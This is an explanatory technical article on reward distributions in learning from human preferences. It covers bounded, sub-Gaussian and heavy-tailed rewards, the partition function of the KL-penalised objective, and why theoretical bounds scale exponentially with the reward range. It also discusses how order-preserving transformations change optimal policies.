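# Unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards in learning from human preferences, and the bounded transformations used to handle them

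## What is a reward in preference training, and when is it called bounded or heavy-tailed?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and an algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The score, called the reward, is a real number, and the usual procedure does not confine it to a range such as 0 to 1. Mathematical studies of preference training often assume a fixed range anyway, and engineers sometimes impose one by transforming the scores before training. How much either step matters depends on how often very large scores occur, which is what the terms "bounded", "light-tailed" and "heavy-tailed"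 describe.

The language model being trained is called the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which stays fixed. The raw reward r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to y as a response to x. It is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people actually care about, and may differ from it.

### From comparisons to scores

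In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut, the starting model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that y beats y' with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function.

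Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one.

The network that computes r is usually a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number. Because a linear layer doesn't limit the size of its output, *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes most reward models as unbounded by construction. The loss doesn't limit the gap between two responses' scores either. If every labeller prefers the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows from 5 to 10 to 20, although the predicted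 probability that this response wins rises only from 99.3% to 99.995% and then even closer to 100%. Comparisons therefore provide very little information about how big a gap should be once it is already large.

Preference comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities. A score of zero therefore has no meaning by itself, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. By convention, developers often shift the scores so that their average is zero. Changing the scale does change the predictions. Under the Bradley–Terry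 model, each unit of difference in reward adds one unit to the log-odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so doubling scores of 2 and 1 raises that probability from 73% to 88%.

### The penalised objective and its partition function

The policy is then trained to score well without moving far from the reference model. For a prompt x, the algorithm seeks the policy that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

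where E_π averages over the policy's own responses and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty weight β sets its price. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from responses like those of the reference model, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere.

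This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average gives

−β · E_π[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if its values summed to 1. In general they sum to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

the partition function. Dividing by Z(x) produces a genuine distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

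and in terms of π* the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum and β log Z(x) is the value it attains. A response that scores β more than another gains a factor of e in relative probability. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves π* alone, so the arbitrary level of the scores does no harm here. (Notation varies: Mroueh writes the penalty weight as 1/β, which puts βr in the exponent.)

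Let R be the score of a response drawn from the reference model for a prompt x. The moment generating function of R is M(t) = E[exp(tR)], and Z(x) = M(1/β). Statisticians call the step from π_ref to π* exponential tilting. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (Townes, 2024) states that tilting requires M(t) to be finite at the chosen t. If M(1/β) is infinite, the formula for π* divides by infinity and defines no policy.

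When the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, Z = exp(μ/β + s²/(2β²)), which is finite for every β. Under π*, the scores are again normal with the same standard deviation, but their mean is μ + s²/β, so halving β doubles the increase in the mean.

### Best-of-N and the win rate

A simpler way to use a reward needs no training of the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves the output from the reference model, it helps to have the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of R, which is F(t) = P(R ≤ t), the share of the reference model's responses that score t or less. If F is continuous, F(R) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1) at u. Provided that no two responses share a score, the divergence of best-of-N from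 the reference model is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. It comes to

log N − (N − 1)/N.

That is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, in natural-log units.

Many papers used the formula as an equality for language models, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses, with scores 0 and 1, best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N. Its divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overstates the divergence when the same response appears repeatedly among the N draws. It is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as for long and varied answers, but it can be loose for short factual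 ones. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at N of about 20 with the Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Mroueh showed that the formula is exact when different responses have different rewards and the CDF is continuous and strictly increasing.

The win rate is the probability that a response from the policy outscores one from the reference model on the same prompt, with ties counting one half. It ignores the size of the scores, and the reference model's win rate against itself is 1/2. Best-of-N achieves at most N/(N + 1), because N of the N + 1 independent draws belong to best-of-N and one to its opponent, and without ties each draw is equally likely to be the highest. Ties lower the win rate. In the two-response example it approaches 0.75 rather than 1 as N grows, because half of the opponents also score 1. Beirami and colleagues also show that any policy's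 win rate is the average rank of its responses among the reference model's responses. This rank is itself used elsewhere as a reward, called the quantile reward.

Multiplying the highest positive scores by a million would keep the ranking the same, so it would not change the divergence of best-of-N or its win rate, but it would change Z enormously. Whether the penalised optimum exists depends on the upper tail of the scores.

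### Five kinds of tail

A reward is bounded if every score lies between −R_max and R_max for some constant R_max. The remaining classes allow scores of any size and differ in how quickly large scores become rare.

R is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter s² if E[exp(λ(R − E[R]))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ. Setting λ = 1/β shows what the condition buys: Z is at most exp(E[R]/β + s²/(2β²)), its value for a normal distribution. Sub-exponential variables satisfy a weaker requirement, that the probability of a score of size t or more is at most 2·exp(−t/K) for some constant K. The sub-Weibull family has both as special cases. A sub-Weibull variable with index θ exceeds size t with probability at most

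2·exp(−(t/K)^θ),

so that θ = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian class, θ = 1 the sub-exponential class, and θ below 1 leaves room for heavier tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use θ in this sense. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, use it for the reciprocal, so their sub-Gaussian case is θ = 1/2.

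Finally, R is heavy-tailed if E[exp(tR)] is infinite for every positive t. The upper tail then falls more slowly than every exponential, and Z is infinite whatever the penalty weight. One example of each kind shows how far apart they are:

| Distribution of R | Class | P(R > 10) | P(R > 100) | Z is finite for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | bounded | 0 | 0 | every β |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | sub-Gaussian | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | every β |
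| Exponential, mean 1 | sub-exponential | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | β above 1 |
| Weibull, P(R > t) = exp(−√t) | sub-Weibull with θ = 1/2, heavy-tailed | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | no β |
| Pareto, P(R > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1 | heavy-tailed, not sub-Weibull | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | no β |

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Tilting it gives another exponential distribution, with mean β/(β − 1). The average score under π* is 2 when β = 2, rises to 11 when β = 1.1, and goes to infinity as β falls to 1. Below 1, no optimum exists. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger β, restores an optimum for the exponential but not for the Weibull. In the Weibull case, scores near t contribute roughly exp(t/β − √t) to Z, and t/β eventually exceeds √t for any β. With β = 1,000, this happens once the score passes one million.

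The sub-Weibull classes are nested. Townes notes that a bounded variable belongs to all of them, and that a variable with a given index also belongs to every class with a smaller index. Membership therefore limits how heavy a variable's tail can be but does not show that the tail is heavy. A normal variable, for example, is also sub-Weibull with θ = 1/2. The Pareto distribution is outside every class because its tail falls as a power of t, which is slower than exp(−(t/K)^θ) for every θ, so a theorem about sub-Weibull rewards does not cover it. The sub-Weibull condition also limits both tails, while Z is sensitive only to the upper one, so a reward model that occasionally gives a catastrophically low score causes no difficulty for π*.

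Multiplying light-tailed variables can produce a heavy-tailed one. Vladimirova and colleagues show that the reciprocals of two sub-Weibull variables' indices add up to the reciprocal of their product's index, so a product of two normal variables is sub-exponential and a product of three can be heavy-tailed. The cube of a normal variable has index 2/3 and is therefore heavy-tailed. Cubing preserves the order of the scores, so two reward functions can rank all responses identically even though one is light-tailed and the other heavy-tailed.

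The term "subexponential" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses it not in the light-tailed sense above but for a subclass of heavy-tailed distributions, those for which the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as one draw does.

### What "unbounded" can mean for a finite set of texts

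A reward model with a finite context window is never strictly heavy-tailed, whatever the reference model. For example, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^599 sequences of 133 tokens. Because that number is finite, one of the sequences has the highest score, so the reward is bounded and Z is a finite sum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call a reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

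The looser definition is the useful one, because a finite maximum may be far higher than any reward a developer will observe. Suppose a reference model's responses all score 0, except for one that scores 100 and has probability 10⁻²⁰. The optimal policy gives that response a probability of about three in a million at β = 3 and 98% at β = 2. The reward is bounded, with R_max = 100, and Z is finite in both cases, yet tens of thousands of samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include the response that the policy at β = 2 nearly always produces.

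Light tails in a sample are also weaker evidence than they seem about scores beyond the sampled range. Suppose sampled scores fit a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and β is 0.1. Under the formula for π*, the average score is then ten standard deviations above the reference model's mean, a level that a normal distribution exceeds about once in 10²³ draws. Nobody has checked that the scores still follow a normal distribution there. A claim about the tails of a real reward model therefore applies only to a range of scores, for a particular reference model and prompt, and the range that matters widens as β shrinks. Researchers can measure part of that range by sampling and by searching for high-scoring texts.

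## Why do proofs about preference training assume a bounded reward?

A typical theorem about preference training bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one after n comparisons. The data record only which response won, so the proof has to go from win rates to rewards, and then from rewards to a policy. Several steps use an upper limit on the reward, R_max, and in two of them its effect is exponential.

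Each step depends on D, the largest possible gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If scores lie between −R_max and R_max, D is 2R_max. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confines scores to the range from −R_max/2 to R_max/2, so its D is R_max. Exponents in this literature often differ by a factor of two only because papers define R_max differently.

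### From win rates to reward gaps

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores g more than its opponent wins with probability p = σ(g). To recover g from an observed win rate, one has to invert σ, and σ is almost flat when g is large. Its slope is

σ'(g) = p(1 − p) = 1/(e^g + 2 + e^(−g)),

which falls roughly as e^(−g). An error in the win rate turns into an error in the gap about 1/σ'(g) times as large.

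Suppose n labellers independently compare the same two responses. The fraction who prefer the first response has variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing its standard error by the slope σ'(g) gives a standard error of about 1/√(n·σ'(g)) for the gap g. The table shows how many comparisons reduce this to half a point.

| True gap | Win probability | Slope of σ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
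| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 billion |

At a reward gap of 10, the weaker response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Over a thousand comparisons, there is a 96% chance that it never wins. If it never wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

A general proof has to cover every pair of responses at once. Let ĝ be the estimated gap and p̂ = σ(ĝ) the win probability that it predicts. By the mean value theorem, p̂ − p equals ĝ − g times the slope of σ at some point between the two gaps. If neither gap exceeds D in size, the slope there is at least e^(−D)/4, so

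|ĝ − g| ≤ 4·e^D·|p̂ − p|.

This is the source of the exponential factor. The inequality requires a limit on the estimated gap as well as the true one, so theorems usually impose R_max on every reward function the fitting procedure may return.

The error in the predicted probabilities needs no such limit. Suppose the developer chooses by maximum likelihood among m candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. If q is the probability that a wrong candidate assigns to a label and p the true probability, the average of √(q/p) under the true probabilities is at most 1, however large the scores. From this it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of (p̂ − p)² is at most 2·log(m/δ)/n. Combining the two inequalities limits the average squared error of the gap to

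32·e^(2D)·log(m/δ)/n.

With D = 10, a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, about 150 billion comparisons would bring this limit down to 1. For the single pair in the table, 22,000 comparisons give the same accuracy. Much of the difference arises because the proof treats a win rate near 100% as if it varied as much as a coin toss, when it varies far less. Accounting for this lower variation reduces the growth in the number of comparisons needed from e^(2D) to e^D, which is still exponential.

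In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the algorithm observes rewards directly, a theorist can divide them all by D and assume a range of 0 to 1 without losing generality. Preference learning doesn't allow this, because the gap between two responses' rewards determines how often people agree on which is better. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 together with the Bradley–Terry model. No gap then exceeds 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time. The slope of σ is never below 0.197 over this range, so inverting σ multiplies errors by at most about 5, which the constant in a bound can absorb. The assumption excludes any pair of responses on which nine people in ten would agree, so it is more than a choice of units.

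### Averages over finite samples

Proofs also use R_max when they replace an expected value by an average over a sample. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores from a range of width D, the probability that the sample average misses the true average by more than t is at most

2·exp(−2nt²/D²).

This bound requires 8 scores to be within half a point with 95% confidence if D is 1, and about 2,950 if D is 20. The number of scores grows only with the square of D. The loss used to fit the reward model is also bounded, since −log σ(g) is at most log(1 + e^D), which is close to D when D is large.

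No such guarantee is possible without some condition on the reward. A response that has probability one in a million and scores a billion adds 1,000 to the true average, but a sample of 1,000 responses will miss it 99.9% of the time. Boundedness is a convenient condition, but light tails can replace it in this part of a proof. Hoeffding's inequality works because a variable confined to a range of width D is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter D²/4. If the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter s² for any other reason, the same argument gives the bound 2·exp(−nt²/(2s²)), which does not depend on R_max. Even a finite variance v is enough for Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of an error of at least t to v/(nt²). Estimating the partition function Z from samples is harder, because the proof must average exp(r/β), whose range is exponential in D/β.

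### From the reference model's responses to the policy's

The comparisons usually involve responses from the reference model, so at this point the proof limits the fitted reward's error only on average over those responses. The policy will produce the same responses with different probabilities.

A bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can shift from the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(r/β)/Z, where β is the penalty weight and Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by D, this multiplier always lies between exp(−D/β) and exp(D/β). For scores between −R_max and R_max, D is 2R_max. An average squared error is therefore at most exp(D/β) times as large under the policy as under the reference model. Theorists call an upper limit on the multiplier a coverage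 constant. Many assume a separate limit, C, because the one derived from R_max is enormous for the small penalty weights used in practice. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, exp(D/β) is about 485 million.

If the reward is unbounded, the multiplier has no upper limit, but its average square under the reference model may still be finite. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, that average is exp(s²/β²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error is then at most exp(s²/(2β²)) times the root-mean-square error under the reference model. The argument therefore still works for light tails like these, but the factor grows rapidly as β shrinks. For s = 1, it is 1.6 at β = 1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1.

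With both exponential factors in hand, a complete bound takes only one more step. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, and e the error of that reward, r̂ − r. The penalised objective of π̂ falls short of the optimum by β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Because both policies are exponential tilts of the same reference model, this shortfall is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of e along the path of tilted policies that leads from one to the other. Every policy on the path is optimal for a mixture of the true and the fitted reward, so the coverage limit applies to all of them. For a single prompt the result is

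shortfall ≤ (8/β) · e^(D/β) · e^(2D) · log(m/δ)/n.

The factor e^(2D) comes from inverting σ, and e^(D/β) comes from changing the distribution over responses. The shortfall decreases quickly, as 1/n, but the constant multiplying 1/n can be so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any dataset that will ever exist. Doubling every score, to describe people with sharper preferences, squares both exponential factors.

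### From a difference between policies to a loss of reward

The penalised objective is a training device, and a user cares about the reward alone. To move from one to the other, proofs use the fact that two similar policies must have similar average rewards if the reward is bounded. For policies π and π',

|E_π[r] − E_π'[r]| ≤ D·√(KL(π ‖ π')/2).

If rewards span a range of D, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most D times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the policies. With a divergence of 0.02 and rewards that span 20 points, the average rewards differ by at most 2.

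If the shortfall in the penalised objective decreases as 1/n, so does the divergence, but the loss of reward decreases only as 1/√n because it scales with the square root of the divergence.

If the reward is unbounded, a small divergence between two policies does not by itself limit the difference in their average rewards. For example, if one response scores a billion and all others score 0, raising its probability from one in ten million to one in a million increases the average reward by 900, although the divergence between the old and new policies is only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The inequality still holds with the reward range D equal to a billion, but it permits a change of about 840,000. A similar square-root bound holds for sub-Gaussian rewards, with the sub-Gaussian parameter s in place of D.

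The penalised optimum, π*, can also have a lower average reward than the best unpenalised policy, π_opt. The gap is at most β·KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref), because π_opt is itself a candidate in the penalised problem. Nika and colleagues include this term when they compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which substitutes β·log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the comparison loss and fits the policy directly. If rewards are linear in d_R features and the policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to normalisation, the remaining error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. A small β reduces the penalty term for both methods but increases DPO's statistical error.

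### Replacing the exponential with a polynomial

The comparison step introduces a factor of e^D when one response nearly always wins, but whether this factor is unavoidable depends on which responses are compared. Consider two responses that score 10 points apart, with nine others spaced one point apart between them. Comparing each pair of neighbours about 200 times takes about 2,000 comparisons, and adding the ten estimated gaps gives the total gap with a standard error of 0.5. Comparing the two responses directly takes 88,000 comparisons to reach the same standard error. In general, the number of comparisons needed when comparing neighbours is proportional to the square of the total gap.

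Chen and colleagues turn a similar idea into an algorithm for online RLHF, the variant in which people label new responses during training. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had conjectured that an exponential dependence on R_max might be unavoidable, and asked whether any online method could avoid it. According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier bounds had that dependence, because of the methods as well as the proofs. Many methods pair a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. Once the policy is well ahead, it wins almost every time, and the labels no longer help it improve. For example, against a reference response that scores 0, responses that score 8 and 10 win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. Each needs about 4,500 comparisons before the difference between their win rates is as large as its own standard error. Comparing the two responses with each other would show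 which is better in a couple of dozen trials, because the better one wins 88% of them.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. Within a stage, the policy provides the first response in every pair, and a fixed model called the sampler provides the second. After each round of labels, the algorithm refits the policy to all the comparisons so far, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler. The bonus encourages the policy to try responses that might turn out to be good. Earlier methods based this bonus on the predicted reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 whatever the reward, so the accumulated shortfall in win rate over T rounds grows only as √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty. Here d is the dimension of the preference model, and R_max does not appear in the bound.

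A lemma converts the shortfall in win rate back into reward. If a response y scores at most 1 point more than the sampler's response y', then the reward that y lacks compared with the best response y* is at most

20·R_max·[P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y')].

An elementary argument shows why no exponential is needed. The best response scores at least as much as y', so its gap to y' is at least 0, while the gap of y to y' is at most 1. The slope of σ is at least 0.105 between −1 and 2. If y scores at most 1 point below the best response, the whole range between the two gaps lies in that interval, so the missing reward is less than 10 times the missing win rate. If y scores more than 1 point below, at least one unit of the range lies there, so the missing win rate is at least 0.105. Since the missing reward cannot exceed R_max, which the paper takes to be at least 1, the two cases prove a stronger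 bound than the lemma states.

At the start, the sampler is the reference model, and good responses may score far more than 1 point above its own. The lemma then fails, but the stage is still useful. The best response would beat the sampler's nearly every time, the trained policy comes close to that win rate, and a win rate well above one half implies a lead of at least some constant number of points. This policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. After about R_max stages, the sampler is strong enough for the lemma to apply. The total number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward is of order

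d·R_max⁷·log(m)/ε²,

again apart from logarithmic factors.

A bound that grows as R_max⁷ is still large at moderate values of R_max. Leaving other constants aside, it is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. It becomes smaller than exp(2R_max) at about 6.6, where the worst response would win about once in 700. The theorem shows that exponential dependence on R_max can be avoided in principle, but how much it improves on older bounds for real preferences depends on the exact exponents in those bounds.

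The theorem also keeps most of the usual assumptions. The reward is still bounded, and the algorithm needs a rough value of R_max in advance because R_max determines the number of stages. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the candidate rewards include the true one, and the preference probabilities are linear in d known features (an appendix extends the result to more general classes). The KL penalty must shrink during training, and the best policy's divergence from the reference model must be moderate. If the best response has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, that divergence is 46.

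In the experiments, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human labellers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for iterated DPO and 73.0% for XPO, the exploration method of Xie and colleagues. These differences are small. The experiments also used a simplified algorithm that leaves out part of the bonus, and they did not vary the reward scale, so they hardly test the theorem.

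A second experiment tested the choice of opponent more directly. It compared ordinary iterated DPO, which draws both responses from the latest policy, with a version that draws one of them from the original model. After three rounds, their win rates against the original model were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively. According to the paper's text, the reward distribution changed markedly between the second and third rounds for ordinary iterated DPO and changed little for the other version. The printed average rewards, −2.63 for ordinary iterated DPO and −0.02 for the other version, imply the reverse, but the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterated DPO, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, a difference of 2.6 points in average reward corresponds to less than two percentage points in win rate.

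### Are real rewards bounded?

The most common objection to these theorems is that a reward model ends in a linear layer with unbounded output, so its design doesn't guarantee any limit R_max. This objection applies to the learned reward, but the theorems also assume the same limit for the true reward that is supposed to generate the labels, and objections to the two assumptions need different answers.

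If the true reward varies by at most D, even the worst response has at least a 1/(1 + e^D) chance of beating the best. Human error makes this plausible. If labellers misread or misclick often enough to choose the worse response 1% of the time, no observed log-odds will exceed 4.6. However, a fixed minimum error rate is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, because reward gaps in that model add up. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, A must beat C 99.99% of the time, which is impossible if labellers choose the worse response 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues regard near-certain preferences as common in practice, for instance on questions with a single correct answer. In those cases R_max may exist but cannot be small.

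Fitting a reward to preference data does not by itself keep the reward bounded. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implicit rewards, the scaled log-ratios between policy and reference model, typically overfit and "trend towards infinite magnitude". Some of the resulting policies even drive the probability of the preferred responses towards zero. The paper proposes training the policy so that its implicit reward matches the score of a separate reward model, which gives the fit a finite target.

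The linear layer outputs the inner product of a weight vector w and the network's final hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text, so the score's range also depends on the hidden state. If the hidden state's length never exceeds H, the score is at most H times the length of w, plus any constant offset. Many networks impose such a limit by rescaling the hidden state just before the last layer, but the limit can be too large to be useful. A state with 4,096 entries, rescaled so that their mean square is 1, has length 64. With a weight vector of length 1, D may be as large as 128, and e^128 is about 4 × 10⁵⁵. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues identify excessive spread in hidden-state lengths as the main source of over-optimisation in reward models, by which they mean a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

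Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fitting, gives a tighter limit in simple cases. Suppose only the last layer is trained, and the loss includes λ times the squared length of w. With w = 0, every predicted probability is one half and the loss is log 2. The best w has a loss no higher than this, so its length is at most √(log 2/λ), and no estimated gap exceeds 2H·√(log 2/λ). For H = 1 and λ = 0.01, this limit is about 16.7. A stronger penalty lowers the limit but may exclude the true reward from the candidates, which breaks another assumption of the theorem. Nika and colleagues find that if the best linear reward still differs from the true one by some amount, RLHF's error includes a constant term of that order, which more data won't remove.

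Clipping replaces every score above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling and every score below a chosen floor with the floor, so it guarantees a range for any network. If developers clip the scores after fitting, they also limit how far the policy can move from the reference model. Clipping does not help with the comparison step, because the labellers were responding to the true gap, which was not clipped. A theorem about the clipped score also does not automatically apply to the quality that people care about.

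A finite set of possible responses must have a highest score, but this is a weak defence of the theorems because their bounds grow exponentially with that maximum, which nobody knows. Finiteness is more useful for bounding coverage, meaning how much more likely a response can be under the optimal policy than under the reference model. Since no probability can exceed 1, this factor is at most 1/π_ref(y | x), however high the response scores. The limit is 100 for a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, but 10²⁰ for one with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰.

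## What does an order-preserving transformation keep, and what does it change?

A developer can make a reward bounded by applying a strictly increasing function with a limited range. For rewards of zero or more, one such function is h(r) = r/(1 + r), which maps 0 to 0, 1 to 0.5 and 10 to about 0.91, and stays below 1 however large the reward is. The transformed reward meets the theorems' boundedness condition with R_max = 1 and keeps all responses in the same order, but the policy with the highest average reward can change.

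### Quantities that depend only on the ranking

If h is strictly increasing, h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b, and h(a) = h(b) exactly when a = b. Applying h to the scores therefore preserves anything that depends only on their order, such as the ranking of the responses to a prompt and which response is best.

Best-of-N sampling uses scores only to compare responses, so given the same N draws and the same tie-breaking rule, it selects the same response under r and h(r). Its output distribution and its divergence from the reference model are therefore also the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however its scores are spaced.

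The win rate is also unchanged if the higher score always wins, because h doesn't change any win, loss or tie. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a response's rank among the reference model's responses. If the winner is instead random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the win rate depends on how far apart the rewards are. A response with reward 10 beats one with reward 1 in 99.99% of comparisons when the probabilities are computed from the raw rewards, but in only 60% when they are computed from the transformed rewards.

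These results still hold if the function differs from prompt to prompt, because each result concerns responses to a single prompt. But using different functions can change how a response to one prompt ranks against a response to another.

A function with a flat stretch, such as clipping, never reverses the order of two responses, but it can create ties. Suppose the reference model gives three responses with equal probability, and they score 0, 1 and 10. Best-of-4 returns the best one 80% of the time. Clipping rewards at 1 makes the top two responses tie. If best-of-4 breaks ties at random, it then returns the best response 49% of the time, and that response's win rate against the middle one falls from 1 to 1/2. Rounding can also create ties, even when the function is strictly increasing in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, r/(1 + r) rounds to exactly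 1 for every reward r above 511.

### A three-response example

A strictly increasing function can change which policy has the higher average reward, as the same three responses show. Suppose one policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the worst response 80% of the time and the best response 20% of the time. The second policy has the higher average on the raw scale, 0.2 × 10 = 2 compared with 1, but the lower average after the transformation, 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.18 compared with 0.50.

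On the raw scale, a mixture of the worst and best responses has a higher average reward than the middle response once the best response's share exceeds 10%. After the transformation, that share must exceed 55%. Other increasing functions can put this threshold anywhere between 0% and 100%, because they can place the middle score anywhere between the other two. For example, cubing the rewards gives 0, 1 and 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%.

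The optimal policy for the penalised objective changes as well. The table gives its probabilities for a uniform reference model.

| Response | Raw reward | Transformed reward | Raw, β = 1 | Transformed, β = 1 | Transformed, β = 1/22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.005% | 19.5% | 0.0000002% |
| Middle | 1 | 0.50 | 0.012% | 32.1% | 0.012% |
| Best | 10 | 0.91 | 99.98% | 48.4% | 99.99% |

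With β = 1, the transformation reduces the best response's share from 99.98% to 48%, and the policy's average raw reward from almost 10 to 5.2. Because the transformation compresses the rewards, a natural remedy is to reduce β, but no single β restores the original odds between every pair of responses. Setting β to 1/22 restores the odds between the best and middle responses to e⁹:1, but changes the odds between the middle and worst responses from 2.7:1 to about 60,000:1.

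Rewards r and u with penalty weights β and β' give the same optimal policy exactly when r/β − u/β' is the same for every response to a given prompt. Equivalently, u = ar + b, where a = β'/β and b may depend on the prompt. We call such a function, with a > 0, a positive linear map.

If a prompt's responses have only two possible rewards, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, every increasing function acts on them as a linear function with positive slope, because a straight line passes through any two points. Transforming the rewards then has the same effect as changing the penalty weight. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that with two rewards, the reference model's probability of success describes its whole reward distribution, while with a continuous reward the full distribution must be estimated.

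### Gambles and expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, explains why the mixture in the example swapped ranks with the middle response. The theory assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility. A policy is a gamble over responses, and its average reward corresponds to expected utility.

Only positive linear maps preserve all preferences between gambles. To see why, take three scores s < m < t, and let p be the probability for which m = (1 − p)s + pt. Receiving m for certain is then exactly as good as a gamble that gives t with probability p and s otherwise. If h preserves this tie, then

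h(m) = (1 − p)·h(s) + p·h(t),

which puts the point (m, h(m)) on the straight line through (s, h(s)) and (t, h(t)). Since this is true of any three scores, all the points lie on one line, and the line slopes upwards because h is increasing.

A positive linear map keeps an unbounded reward unbounded, so no transformation that makes the reward bounded can preserve every preference between policies.

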